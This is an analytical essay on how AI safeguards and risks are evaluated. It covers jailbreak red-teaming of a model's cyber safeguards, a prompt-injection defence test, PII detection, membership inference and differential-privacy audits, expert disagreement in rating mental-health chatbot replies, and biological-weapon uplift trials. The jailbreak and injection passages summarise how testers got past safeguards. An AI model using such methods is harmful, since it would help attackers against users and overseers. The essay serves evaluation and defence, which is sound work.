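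### What security specialists find

Security specialists can estimate how long a skilled team needs to break a system and what the team can then do with it. Anthropic expects Fable 5's cyber safeguards to hold for several days against top experts, a claim that can't be confirmed or refuted by measuring an error rate on a fixed test set.

An outside partner tried 30 public jailbreaks on Fable 5, and all of them failed. However, the UK AI Security Institute got the model to answer single questions about offensive cyber work within a few hours. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but not to complete long tasks reliably. Another tester, Trajectory Labs, got Opus 4.8, running with nearly identical safeguards, to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. Adapting that attack to the launch version of the safeguards took five days.

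The conditions of a test limit what failed attacks can show. In Fable 5's bug bounty, all of the roughly 100,000 public attempts targeted Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, not Fable 5. Participants also couldn't automate their attacks through an API or go back a step after being blocked, while real attackers may be able to do both.

Specialists can also attack parts of the system that a text classifier doesn't cover. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a test for defences that restrict an agent's actions. The attackers in this test know the rules, and may try to disguise where information came from or persuade the user to approve a harmful step. The testers also measure how much useful work the agent still completes and how often it asks for approval. The number of requests matters because people who receive them constantly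 may start approving them without reading.

A specialist who finds such a weakness can recommend a change that requires no detection, such as removing the agent's access to a payment system.

### Finding personal data in text

Companies use personal-data detectors to remove names, addresses and account numbers from documents, training data and chatbot answers. Pattern-based detectors look for text with a fixed shape, such as a US Social Security number, which has nine digits in groups of three, two and four. According to *PIIBench* (2026), rule-based tools such as Microsoft's Presidio can find Social Security and credit card numbers but fail on names in free text, job titles in sentences and usernames in computer logs. A learned detector uses context to label each stretch of text, so it can recognise "Rose" as a person in one sentence and a flower in another.

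The two types of detector can differ most on the most sensitive data. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) compared five detectors on 1,000 records drawn from a collection in 25 languages. The rule-based detector found only 7% of the identifiers in the most sensitive categories, whereas the language models did better on those categories than on any others. An overall score can hide such a failure. If 5% of identifiers were highly sensitive, a detector that found 7% of those and 90% of the rest would still have an overall recall of about 86%.

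Scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare because each benchmark has its own list of what to detect. *Fine-Tuning Over Architectural Complexity* (2026) describes collections with 29 to 63 types of label. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) describes a benchmark that counts an identifier as personal data only if it refers to the author of the text.

Labels can also be missing. When OpenAI tested its Privacy Filter on a public dataset, a language model reviewed apparent false alarms and judged about 10,000 of them to be real personal data that the labels had omitted. Not counting these as errors raised the filter's F1 score. The correction is reasonable, but a review of what the filter flagged can't find identifiers that both the filter and the labels missed.

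Even an accurate detector leaves many documents partly exposed. Suppose a detector has a recall of 98% for each identifier, and a record contains ten. If misses are independent, the chance that it finds all ten is:

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

In 10,000 such records, the detector would miss about 2,000 of the 100,000 identifiers, and about 1,830 records would still contain at least one. The records in *REDACT* average about 24 identifiers each, which makes the problem worse.

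| Recall per identifier | Records with 10 identifiers fully cleaned | Records with 24 identifiers fully cleaned |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 29% |
| 98% | 82% | 62% |
| 99% | 90% | 79% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% |

Real misses are not independent, because a detector that fails to recognise an unusual name will probably miss it every time. If all 2,000 misses fell in 200 records, 98% of the records would be clean. A developer who wants to know how many records are safe to share should therefore directly measure the proportion that are fully clean.

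Removing every identifier may not make a record anonymous. A record without a name might describe the only 43-year-old midwife on a small island, and anyone who lives there would know who she is.

### When sharing a fact is a breach

According to the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, privacy means that information flows according to the norms of the setting where someone shared it. Those norms depend on who the information is about, what kind it is, who sends it, who receives it and on what terms. Sharing the same fact can therefore be proper in one setting and a breach in another. For example, a patient expects a doctor to tell a pharmacist about an illness, but not to tell the patient's employer.

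A personal-data detector can identify the kind of information in a text and perhaps whom it is about, but it usually can't determine whether the recipient should have it. Blocking every diagnosis would make a medical assistant useless, while allowing them all would let through a letter that reveals a patient's diagnosis to their employer.

Testers can measure privacy risk more directly by checking where the information ends up. OpenAI placed its models in simulated workplaces with email, messaging and sales software, and counted unauthorised transfers of data. The rate was 14.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4.3% for Astra. A written policy on when to ask the user for confirmation reduced Sol's rate to 8.8% but barely changed Astra's, which was 4.5%. People still had to decide which transfers were unauthorised, and in a hospital or a bank that decision requires someone who knows the rules of the field.

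### Memorised data and membership tests

Filtering documents now does not remove personal data that a model has already learned. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), describes such data as "absorbed" in the model's parameters, from which someone may be able to recover it. Testers with access to the training data can look for memorised text by giving the model the start of a training document and checking whether it continues word for word. A detector that reads only the model's answer can't distinguish a memorised phone number from an invented one.

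A membership test is used to judge whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Models tend to assign higher probability to text they were trained on, so the tester measures the probability the model assigns to the record, often compares it with the probabilities other models assign, and flags the record if the score passes a threshold. Like any classifier, the test has a detection rate and a false positive rate.

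The false positive rate of a membership attack is difficult to measure because the tester needs records that resemble the training data but were definitely not in it. Articles published after training ended are convenient, but they mention new people and events, which would make them less predictable to the model anyway. A test that seems to detect training data may then only be distinguishing old articles from new ones. Zhang, Das and colleagues argue in a 2024 paper, which the EDPB lists among its research, that membership attacks cannot prove that a model trained on someone's data.

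A negative result is also weak evidence, since a better test might find what this one missed. A correct positive doesn't mean that anyone could extract the record, but it can still be a serious breach, because learning that a person's file was in a dataset of HIV patients reveals the diagnosis.

### Differential privacy and its audits

Differential privacy limits what any such test can achieve, including tests nobody has invented yet. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one person's records are missing from D′. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair in either order and every set S of possible results:

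P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) in S) + δ

With a small ε (epsilon), training is almost as likely to produce any given model without a person's data as with it. The δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where this limit fails. Developers usually achieve this guarantee by capping each training example's influence and adding random noise, which tends to make the model less accurate.

The definition directly limits membership tests:

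detection rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, a test with a false positive rate of 1% can detect at most 2.7% of members. If ε is 8, e^ε is about 2,981 and the guarantee allows a nearly perfect test. A company's claim that it used differential privacy therefore means little without the values of ε and δ.

The strength of the guarantee also depends on what counts as one person's data. If the guarantee covers a single message and someone wrote ten, the ε for that person can be ten times as large. The guarantee doesn't prevent inferences from general patterns. A model may learn that smoking causes cancer and apply this to a smoker who was never in the data.

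The mathematical proof covers the procedure as written, but the software may contain mistakes. For example, a programmer might cap the average influence of a group of examples instead of each one. An auditor can check by planting artificial records. Suppose the auditor prepares 1,000 of them, adds a random half to the training data, and runs a membership test on all 1,000. The test flags 30% of the included records and 5% of the others. Ignoring δ, the real ε must be at least:

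ln(0.30 / 0.05) ≈ 1.8

Allowing for sampling error lowers this to about 1.3. If the developer claimed an ε of 1, the claim is almost certainly false. If the test had instead flagged 6% and 5%, the result would be consistent with the claim but wouldn't prove it, because a stronger test might have separated the records better. An audit can show that a guarantee is false, but to establish that it holds, an expert has to check the proof and confirm that the code follows it.

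### When regulators treat a model as anonymous

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, doesn't apply to anonymous information. The Irish regulator asked the EDPB, which issues guidance to the EU's national data protection authorities, whether a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. The EDPB answered in December 2024 that such models aren't always anonymous and that regulators must decide case by case.

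For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood of extracting training subjects' personal data directly from it must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, even by accident. Regulators have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model built to imitate a particular person's voice from recordings can't qualify.

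An output filter helps against attacks made through queries, but may do nothing against someone who has the model itself. Regulators should therefore also look at how the developer chose and reduced the training data, whether it used techniques such as differential privacy, and how it tested the model. They may expect more testing of a public model than of one that only employees can use. The EDPB adds that passing tests against widely known attacks is evidence only of resistance to those attacks. If a developer's documents don't show that its measures worked, it may have breached the GDPR's accountability rule.

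The opinion relied on guidance from 2014, which the EDPB is now replacing. In July 2026 it adopted *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) as a draft for public comment. The draft takes account of the September 2025 ruling by the EU's highest court in EDPS v SRB. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that in practice the same dataset can be personal data for one holder and anonymous for another. A hospital may be able to identify the patients in a set of records while an independent research institute that receives extracts cannot.

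The consultation on the draft guidelines ran until October 30, 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The legal definition of personal data may also change, since EU institutions have been negotiating reforms to the GDPR.

Under the draft, data is safely anonymous if it passes three tests: no record has a unique combination of attributes, nobody can link records to other information about the same person, and nobody can infer anything specific and meaningful about an individual from the data. Data that fails a test isn't automatically personal, but it needs further analysis.

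For the inference test, the EDPB suggests comparing two versions of the data, one produced with a person's records and one without. If an inference about the person works equally well from both, it comes from knowledge about the wider population and doesn't count against anonymity. Differential privacy is based on a similar comparison, but it limits how much any person's records can affect any result, rather than testing one inference about one person. Applying the EDPB's test to a large AI model would mean retraining it without that person's records. Few developers could afford to do that for even a few people, so regulators will probably have to rely on mathematical guarantees, audits with planted records and expert judgment of both.

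## How far experts agree on what is safe

Using experts' labels as the standard for classifiers and judges assumes that other experts would have given much the same labels. Mental health is a hard case for this assumption, because nobody can test a chatbot's reply to a suicidal user the way chemists can test whether a recipe works. Studies in mental health have found that agreement among experts ranges from very poor to fairly good.

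### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot answers to invented messages about suicide, psychosis, eating disorders and other problems. The answers came from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. Each psychiatrist scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, using written descriptions of each score. Before starting, they spent 90 minutes reviewing the scales and practising together.

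They still agreed poorly. The ICC for a single rater ranged from 0.09 for boundaries and ethical disclaimers (how clearly the chatbot states its limits) to 0.30 for active listening. The paper treats anything below 0.40 as poor. For all factors together the ICC was 0.27, so only about 27% of the variation in scores reflected differences between the answers.

The psychiatrists tended to disagree more about the most dangerous subjects. Individual ratings differed from the three psychiatrists' mean by an average of 0.60 points when an answer risked supporting suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD. The paper says that suicide and self-harm produced the most disagreement, but its table shows slightly more for reinforcing hallucinations than for suicide. The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but small, about a seventh of a point.

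Much of the disagreement was systematic. Expert C gave lower scores than Expert A on average (3.64 against 4.19). On the boundaries factor, Expert C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, including 163 of the 170 that Expert A scored 4.

Jafari and colleagues interviewed the psychiatrists to find out why their ratings differed. Expert A asked first whether an answer could hurt someone, and generally passed it if it couldn't. Expert B looked for empathy and practical next steps, because a harmless but cold answer may make a person close the chat and not try again. Expert C stressed cultural context, and gave a high score for boundaries only if the chatbot reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if the chatbot suggested professional help and didn't claim to be giving therapy.

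### How much the philosophies explain

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the experts' differing approaches are coherent clinical philosophies, so further training would not remove the disagreement. As Expert B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." The scores for boundaries support this view, because Expert C could state a rule and had almost always followed it.

The evidence is weaker for the other factors. Only one psychiatrist represented each philosophy, so the study can't separate the effect of a philosophy from one person's habits. Each psychiatrist also rated each answer only once, so we don't know how consistently they would rate the same answer over time. Inconsistency of that kind would also lower the ICC.

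The paper is also unclear about whether a high harm score means more harm or less. Expert C gave the highest scores, averaging 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood. Jafari and colleagues interpret this as C seeing the most danger in the answers, which would fit a uniformly strict clinician. But elsewhere the paper describes 5 as the best score on every factor, which would mean C saw the least danger. The second reading is more plausible, since the first would mean that C considered nearly every answer close to maximally harmful.

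Another result sounds worse than it is. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among any number of raters:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha uses the same scale as kappa, so 0 means agreement no better than chance. For boundaries it was −0.20, and Jafari and colleagues write that when one rater scored high, others systematically scored low. A difference in strictness can produce a negative alpha by itself. Suppose A gave every answer a 4 and C gave every answer a 2. The squared difference between their scores would always be 4, while the average squared difference between two scores drawn at random from the whole pool would be 2. Alpha would be 1 − 4/2 = −1, even though A and C never disagreed about which answer was better.

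Developers can correct for differences in strictness by subtracting each rater's average score. That would have recovered little information from Expert C's boundaries scores, which were nearly all the same.

When the researchers later polled over 100 psychiatrists at a professional meeting, the psychiatrists split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026). The poll makes it less likely that the original three were unusual, but it doesn't show that philosophy caused the split.

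### A form with 30 items

Clinicians agreed much more closely in a study of VERA-MH, an open-source automated test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) used language models to play the users in 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Three licensed clinicians from a group of six rated each conversation on five dimensions, including whether the chatbot detected the risk and whether it guided the user to human care.

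Each dimension had four possible ratings: best practice, suboptimal but low potential for harm, high potential for harm, and not relevant. The clinicians worked through a form with 30 specific items, and the most serious problem they found determined the rating.

Agreement among the clinicians, measured by alpha, was 0.77. An automated judge, GPT-4o, filled in the same form and reached 0.81 against the clinicians' majority rating. A majority rating is easier to match than an individual's because it cancels out some personal quirks. When Bentley and colleagues counted the judge as one more clinician, alpha for the whole group was 0.76, so the judge agreed with the clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

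An alpha near 0.8 still leaves room for serious errors. At least one clinician dissented on a quarter of the 450 ratings. The most common disagreement was between the best rating and the worst, probably because one item on the form can move a rating from one to the other. Four judges missed between 15% and 23% of the ratings that the clinicians' majority called high potential for harm.

The form also settles some questions that the Stanford psychiatrists had to answer for themselves. For example, Experts A and C disagreed about whether a chatbot needs to remind the user that it is an AI. VERA-MH's rules rate a chatbot that never does so as suboptimal, so clinicians using the form don't have to decide. The high alpha shows that clinicians can apply this rule consistently, but not that they would all have chosen it. The developers did, however, consult outside clinicians, researchers and people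 who had experienced suicidal thoughts.

### Twenty-seven doctors and a slider

A third study also found low agreement, this time including an automated judge in the comparison. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, audited nine chatbots in 810 simulated conversations with vulnerable users. To check the automated judge, they had 27 medical doctors rate 375 single exchanges on a 1-to-10 slider from "safe and appropriate" to "clearly harmful".

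The judge's scores correlated with the doctors' at r = 0.49. When two doctors rated the same exchange, their scores correlated at 0.41. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that the judge's scores were at least as reliable as an independent clinical judgment.

This comparison is uncertain. The 0.41 comes from only 104 exchanges, and its 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.24 to 0.56, so the two correlations may not differ. Most of the doctors were also not known to be mental-health specialists. Of the ten who gave a specialty, six were general practitioners, three were non-specialist doctors and one was an anaesthesiologist.

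One psychiatrist agreed with the judge much more closely, with an ICC of 0.73 on whole conversations. But that psychiatrist was the paper's first author and had helped write the user profiles and choose the risk dimensions, so this was hardly an independent check.

### Why the figures differ

| Study | What experts rated | How they rated it | Agreement among experts | Agreement with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
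| Jafari and colleagues | 360 single answers | Eight factors, 1 to 5 | ICC 0.27, alpha 0.15 | Not tested |
| Bentley and colleagues | 90 whole conversations | 30 items leading to four categories | Alpha 0.77 | Alpha 0.81 with the majority |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 375 single exchanges | One slider, 1 to 10 | r = 0.41, ICC 0.31 | r = 0.49 with individual doctors |

The choice of statistic explains little of the gap between the first two studies, since alpha is available for both and is about five times as high in the second. It matters more for the third study, where Weilnhammer and colleagues used both a correlation and an ICC. A correlation doesn't count differences in strictness between doctors as disagreement, and they also subtracted each doctor's average before computing it. The form of ICC they used normally does count those differences, which may be why the ICC is lower than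 the correlation.

The rubric probably matters most. All three studies gave raters written guidance, so the difference lies in how much the guidance left to their judgment. Raters can agree more easily on whether a chatbot gave a crisis number than on whether its empathy deserves a 3 or a 4.

Agreement may also depend on how much of the conversation raters see. The VERA-MH clinicians could see whether a chatbot eventually asked about suicide, while someone rating a single exchange has to imagine the rest. Expert B pointed out that two raters may picture different patients behind the same message.

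Reliability scores also fall when the cases hardly differ. Ratings in the VERA-MH study were spread fairly evenly over the categories, whereas some of the Stanford ratings clustered at one score. But a narrow range of cases can't be the whole explanation for poor agreement, because Weilnhammer and colleagues deliberately picked exchanges from every level of their judge's scale and their doctors still agreed poorly.

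A test can also look reliable because it includes many easy cases. In *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), ten clinicians checked an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 30 simulated conversations with teenagers, using 22 safety criteria. The judge matched the clinicians' majority on 91% of 612 decisions, but most of these were only about whether a criterion applied, such as whether a conversation involved medication. Alpha was 0.66 on the 58 decisions where a criterion did apply and the judge had to grade the chatbot's response. The 91% also excludes 46 decisions on which the clinicians had no majority, and those were probably among the hardest.

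Mock and colleagues then used this judge on 32,555 conversations and found that telling chatbots they were talking to a teenager cut the failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%. The improvement is better established than either rate, because if the judge makes the same proportion of errors in both conditions, those errors shrink the difference rather than create it.

The raters also differed. Jafari and colleagues chose psychiatrists with different specialties and outlooks. All six VERA-MH clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test, and received feedback on their agreement after every 30 conversations. None of the studies varied one of these conditions while holding the others fixed. If the Stanford psychiatrists rated the same 360 answers with a form like VERA-MH's, the results would show how much of their disagreement a tighter rubric removes.

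### The best score a judge can get

Unreliable expert ratings limit how well any judge can score against them. Suppose each expert's rating is the experts' shared view plus a personal error. Reliability, which the ICC estimates, is then the fraction of the variation in ratings that comes from the shared view.

A perfect judge would report the shared view exactly. Its scores would still differ from an expert's ratings because of the expert's error, and the highest correlation it could normally reach is:

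maximum correlation = √reliability

With the doctors' ICC of 0.31, the maximum correlation is √0.31, or about 0.56. The judge's correlation of 0.49 is 88% of this maximum. The 88% is probably too high, because the judge's correlation isn't affected by differences in strictness and the ICC is. Using the 0.41 correlation between doctors as the reliability gives a maximum of 0.64, and 0.49 is about 77% of that.

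The same reasoning explains how a judge can agree with doctors more than they agree with each other. A comparison between two doctors includes both doctors' errors, while a comparison between a doctor and a perfectly consistent judge includes only the one doctor's errors. The judge can therefore have a higher agreement rate even if it knows nothing that the doctors don't.

Averaging several experts raises the limit, because their errors partly cancel. If the errors are independent, the reliability of an average of k experts is:

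reliability of average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of one expert.

| Experts averaged | Reliability of the average | Maximum correlation for a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

Testers who can't afford to have ten experts rate every answer can estimate the limit by having several experts rate a subset. They can then report that limit next to the judge's score.

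A judge can beat the limit by copying one expert's errors. For example, a judge that gave every answer a 2 for boundaries would match Expert C 92% of the time without reading any answers. A judge trained on one panel's labels therefore needs testing against experts from outside that panel. Even a judge at the limit has learned only what experts agree on, which may be wrong.

### Keeping only the clear cases

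Another way to raise agreement is to discard the cases on which experts are unsure. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) did this in *TASTE* to test whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research, which also have no right answer to check against. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, first alone and then after discussing them in pairs.

Before the discussions, a second researcher shared the first one's preference between two proposals 53% of the time, little better than chance. Afterwards the figure was 49%, so discussion did not help overall. Agreement rose only where the first researcher reported strong confidence, from 59% to 68%, and this was fewer than a fifth of cases. Baig and colleagues then kept only the strong-confidence preferences in which the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points out of five. This left the 92 clearest pairs, and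 the estimated agreement of 77% applies only to them.

Models did worse on the same pairs. The best, Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, and the others were close to chance; each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions. These figures imply that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that addressed the same question. Models tended to prefer whichever proposal answered the question more directly, although the instructions told raters not to focus on that. So part of the gap comes from applying the wrong criterion, which may be easier to fix than poor judgment.

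Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, but Baig and colleagues found that both scored near chance on these pairs.

A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and that the models couldn't search the web. The first point is correct, since the schedule allowed 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes of discussion for every 15 proposals. Some of the researchers' disagreement may reflect hurried reading. Transcripts of the discussions show that some researchers had misread a proposal and others disagreed about whether a technique would work.

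### Training on averaged labels

Averaging experts' scores removes the effect of misreadings fairly well, because different people misread different things. It works less well when experts disagree on principle. If one psychiatrist scores an answer 5, another 3 and another 1, the average is 3, the same as if all three had found it mediocre. A classifier trained on the average can't learn which answers experts disagree about.

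The result also depends on who was on the panel. Suppose a third of psychiatrists would call a certain kind of answer unsafe because it lacks a reminder that the chatbot is an AI. If a developer picks three psychiatrists at random and takes a majority vote, the label will be "unsafe" about 26% of the time. With nine, it will be "unsafe" about 14% of the time, and with a very large panel almost never. Larger panels make the label more stable because they more reliably outvote the third of the profession who would call the answer unsafe, but those psychiatrists still hold that view.

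If three psychiatrists label the whole training set, the classifier will apply their majority's standard to every answer it checks. Its developers might then report excellent accuracy on a test set labelled by the same three people, but that result wouldn't show that another panel would have produced a different classifier.

Jafari and colleagues warn that classifiers such as Llama Guard may inherit contested judgments of this kind. The risk is real, but their study doesn't measure how large it is. They collected scores from 1 to 5, whereas many safety classifiers learn from labels of "safe" or "unsafe". Two experts who score an answer 4 and 5 disagree on the scale but would probably both call it safe. The VERA-MH results are more worrying, since the most common disagreement was between ratings of best practice and high potential for harm.

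### Keeping the disagreement

Jafari and colleagues recommend that developers keep each expert's ratings separate. Experts would state their clinical approach before rating, and developers would store the ratings by approach. A crisis hotline could then give more weight to experts whose approach suits its callers. Where experts disagree most, the system would behave more cautiously or pass the conversation to a person.

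Separate labels would at least let developers see when they are choosing between standards. If they average the labels, they make that choice without noticing. Keeping the labels separate would also preserve the information needed to change the choice later. But a filter must either block an answer or allow it, so somebody still has to pick a standard for each product.

Disagreement is also worth preserving only if it reflects a difference of view. If an expert misread an answer, a developer who kept that rating as a legitimate perspective would be training on noise. Asking the same experts to rate some answers twice would help to separate the two, since raters who disagree on principle should repeat their earlier scores more often than careless ones. The VERA-MH results suggest that a specific rubric can remove many of the errors first.

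Having people review contested conversations would take a lot of labor. Bentley and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 1.2 million people a week indicate a suicide plan or intent to ChatGPT. Reading one conversation from each of a quarter of those users, at five minutes per conversation, would take 25,000 hours a week, or about 625 full-time reviewers.

More cautious behaviour is easier, but it favours Expert A's standard over Expert B's. A chatbot that answers every contested message with little more than a hotline number would probably satisfy Expert A, who passed answers that did no harm. Expert B would count it as a failure if the user closed the chat and didn't seek help again. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that cutting off supportive conversations may do the most harm to people who can't easily see a professional.

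## Tests that experts run on a model before release

Experts who test what a model can do can often check their judgments against an outcome, unlike a psychiatrist who rates a chatbot's reply. They can run an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) to see whether it breaks into the target, or follow a laboratory protocol to see whether it yields the intended product. Weapons are harder to test, because no responsible tester will build one to find out whether a model's plan works.

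Experts rely on indirect tests. Red teamers with expertise in a dangerous field press the model for help and judge how good the help is. An uplift trial measures how much the model improves people's performance by comparing people who have it with people who have only the internet or a different model. In laboratory validation, scientists carry out a safe procedure that the model wrote, or compare its predictions with experimental results. Security specialists can have the model attack real software in a closed laboratory and check whether it broke in.

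Before releasing Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, Anthropic used several of these methods alongside automated tests. The hardest question was whether the model could help someone create a new kind of biological or chemical weapon.

### Replacing a scarce specialist

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is called CB-2. A model crosses this threshold if a well-resourced team could use the model to design and deploy such a weapon from start to finish without recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists. A model can be very useful to a weapons team and still fall below the threshold if it can't replace such a specialist.

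Anthropic generally ran the tests with people on an earlier "helpful-only" version of the model, because refusals would have hidden what it could do. The table shows the main biology tests.

| Test | Who did the work | Result for Mythos 5 | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-run: red teaming | Biological-defence specialists, some from the consultancy Deloitte | Two biologists rated it equal to or better than a knowledgeable specialist | Earlier models |
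| Human-run: catastrophic scenario trial | Five teams of three | Moderate to high uplift, but critical gaps in every plan | Shared scoring rubric |
| Human-run: tabletop exercise | Six teams of two, 16 hours | Two of three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams | Specialist teams |
| Automated: long virology tasks | The model | 0.77 and 0.91 | Above 0.80 is notable |
| Automated: virology questions with images | The model | 0.56 | Experts average 0.221 |
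| Automated: evading the screening of DNA orders | The model | Workable designs for 2 of 10 pathogens | 10 of 10 is "low concern" |
| Automated: RNA prediction and design | The model, eight attempts | Above the 90th percentile on prediction and the 75th on design | 57 skilled people |
| Automated: virus-shell prediction | The model, eight attempts per condition | Highest median of any model tested | A specialised protein model |

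### Six teams and a rice disease

Anthropic considers the tabletop exercise its strongest single piece of evidence that the model might cross the threshold. Each team had to plan how to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Every team paired a PhD biologist with someone skilled at using language models. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, including two world-leading experts, and three were general microbiologists.

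Two of the generalist teams beat all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But with only six teams, generalists would take the top two places one time in five if the ranking were random. Every team also had the model, so the exercise can't show that the specialists would have won without it.

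Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. The teams needed two days, which suggests a 36-fold saving in time. Nobody did the work without AI, though, so the saving is based on the graders' estimate and wasn't measured.

The scenario trial resembled the actual danger more closely. Each of the five teams had a biologist, an operational expert and an experienced user of language models. The teams reported that the model helped substantially with most steps, but they all chose the same class of agent, and every plan turned out to have critical gaps. If the model steered them all to the same idea, the five results are less independent than they look. Anthropic calls these teams "domain expert" in one place and "non-expert" in another, presumably because the biologists did not specialise in the relevant field. It is therefore unclear whether the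 model was improving the abilities of experts or non-experts.

In a parallel chemistry trial, seven chemists with PhDs worked with the model and three worked with only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift over the internet group, but with three people in that group, one unusually good or bad chemist could change the result considerably.

Small trials can mislead testers. If 20% of people can complete a task with the internet alone and 40% can do it with a model, then in a trial with ten people per group, the model group would do no better than the other about 22% of the time. Testers would need about 80 people per group to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Recruiting that many novices is feasible, but recruiting that many world-leading specialists is nearly impossible because there may not be 80 of them.

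### What the automated tests measured

Automated tests avoid the shortage of people, and Anthropic can rerun them on every new model. Their scores need careful reading too.

The scoring of the virology questions with images may exaggerate a model's lead over experts. Each question has between four and ten statements, and an answer earns credit only if it picks out every true statement and no false ones. If each question had six statements and errors were independent, an expert who judges each statement correctly 78% of the time would get about 22% of questions right (0.78⁶), and a model that judges each correctly 91% of the time would get about 57%. So although the model's score of 0.56 is about two and a half times the experts' 0.221, it could reflect a lead of 13 percentage points per statement.

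On one long virology task, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, just below the 0.80 mark and the 0.81 that its predecessor, Mythos Preview, scored. Anthropic found that the new model wrote shorter answers and skipped small steps that earned marks. The company did not treat the drop as a real loss of ability, which seems right. But under a strict rule based on the score, the newer model would have counted as less dangerous because it was more concise.

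The two tests from Dyno Therapeutics used unpublished data, so the model could not have memorised the answers. For the RNA test, people and models received sequences with measured scores, predicted the scores of other sequences, and designed new ones. The human participants came from the top of the US labour market for combined biology and machine learning skills, and had two to three hours. One of Mythos 5's eight attempts produced a better design than the best human participant's.

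In the virus-shell test, Anthropic gave the models training data that was potentially misleading because some of it came from a different type of virus. Earlier models did worse with this data than without it. Mythos 5 performed about the same either way, which Anthropic saw as a sign of better scientific judgment.

### How Anthropic weighed the two

Human red teamers came to nearly the opposite conclusion about the model's judgment. They found that it favoured complicated designs over simple ones that were more likely to work. It presented optimistic plans and withdrew them when challenged. It also often identified a scientific flaw in a request but carried out the request anyway.

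These findings are compatible. The virus-shell test had a clear score, and doing well on it depended on deciding which data to trust. In a weapons programme, someone would have to decide without a score whether a whole plan was worth pursuing. Similarly, Anthropic gave less weight to impressive test results because AI systems tend to do worse in real work than on well-specified tasks.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, mainly because the model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new and had poor strategic judgment. The company acknowledged that it could not test the biological designs in a laboratory, so nobody knows whether they would work. It believed the model could still speed up a well-resourced expert team and "materially increase their chances of success".

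The human-run tests provided both the strongest argument that the model had crossed the threshold and the main reasons to think it hadn't. The automated tests alone would have been more alarming, because the model did very well on most of them and they didn't measure ideation or the quality of a long plan. But the reasons against are weakest for the most worrying users. Red teamers with more expertise got more out of the model, so a skilled team could supply the ideas and correct the mistakes itself, without needing the model to replace an expert.

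### Whether common biology tests understate uplift

Most published biology tests ask a model one question at a time. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) argues that this probably underestimates the risk, because a real user can ask follow-up questions for days and get help with each mistake. Anthropic's longer trials with earlier models found notable uplift in planning how to acquire a bioweapon, which contributed to the stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. *LLM Novice Uplift* also points out that such trials usually cover only one model, whereas a determined person can use several.

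The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared novices who used leading models to write a protocol for recovering a virus with novices who had only the internet. Those who used the models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol. The 95% confidence interval is 2.8 to 7.9, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Odds are not the same as probability, however:

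odds = probability of success / probability of failure

If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would have been 0.25. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 4.7 gives 1.175, which corresponds to a success rate of about 54% with a model. If 50% of the internet group had succeeded, the rate with a model would have been about 82%. The same odds ratio can therefore mean that the model nearly triples the success rate or raises it by about two thirds.

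One reply is that writing a protocol is not the main obstacle. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) distinguishes knowledge from the practical skill needed to carry out a procedure, and notes that few public studies have measured that skill. In its pilot study, participants attempted a complex but common laboratory procedure with either the internet alone or the internet plus ChatGPT o1. A test of written answers could overstate the danger if people can't carry out good instructions, or understate it if a model is good at fixing practical mistakes.

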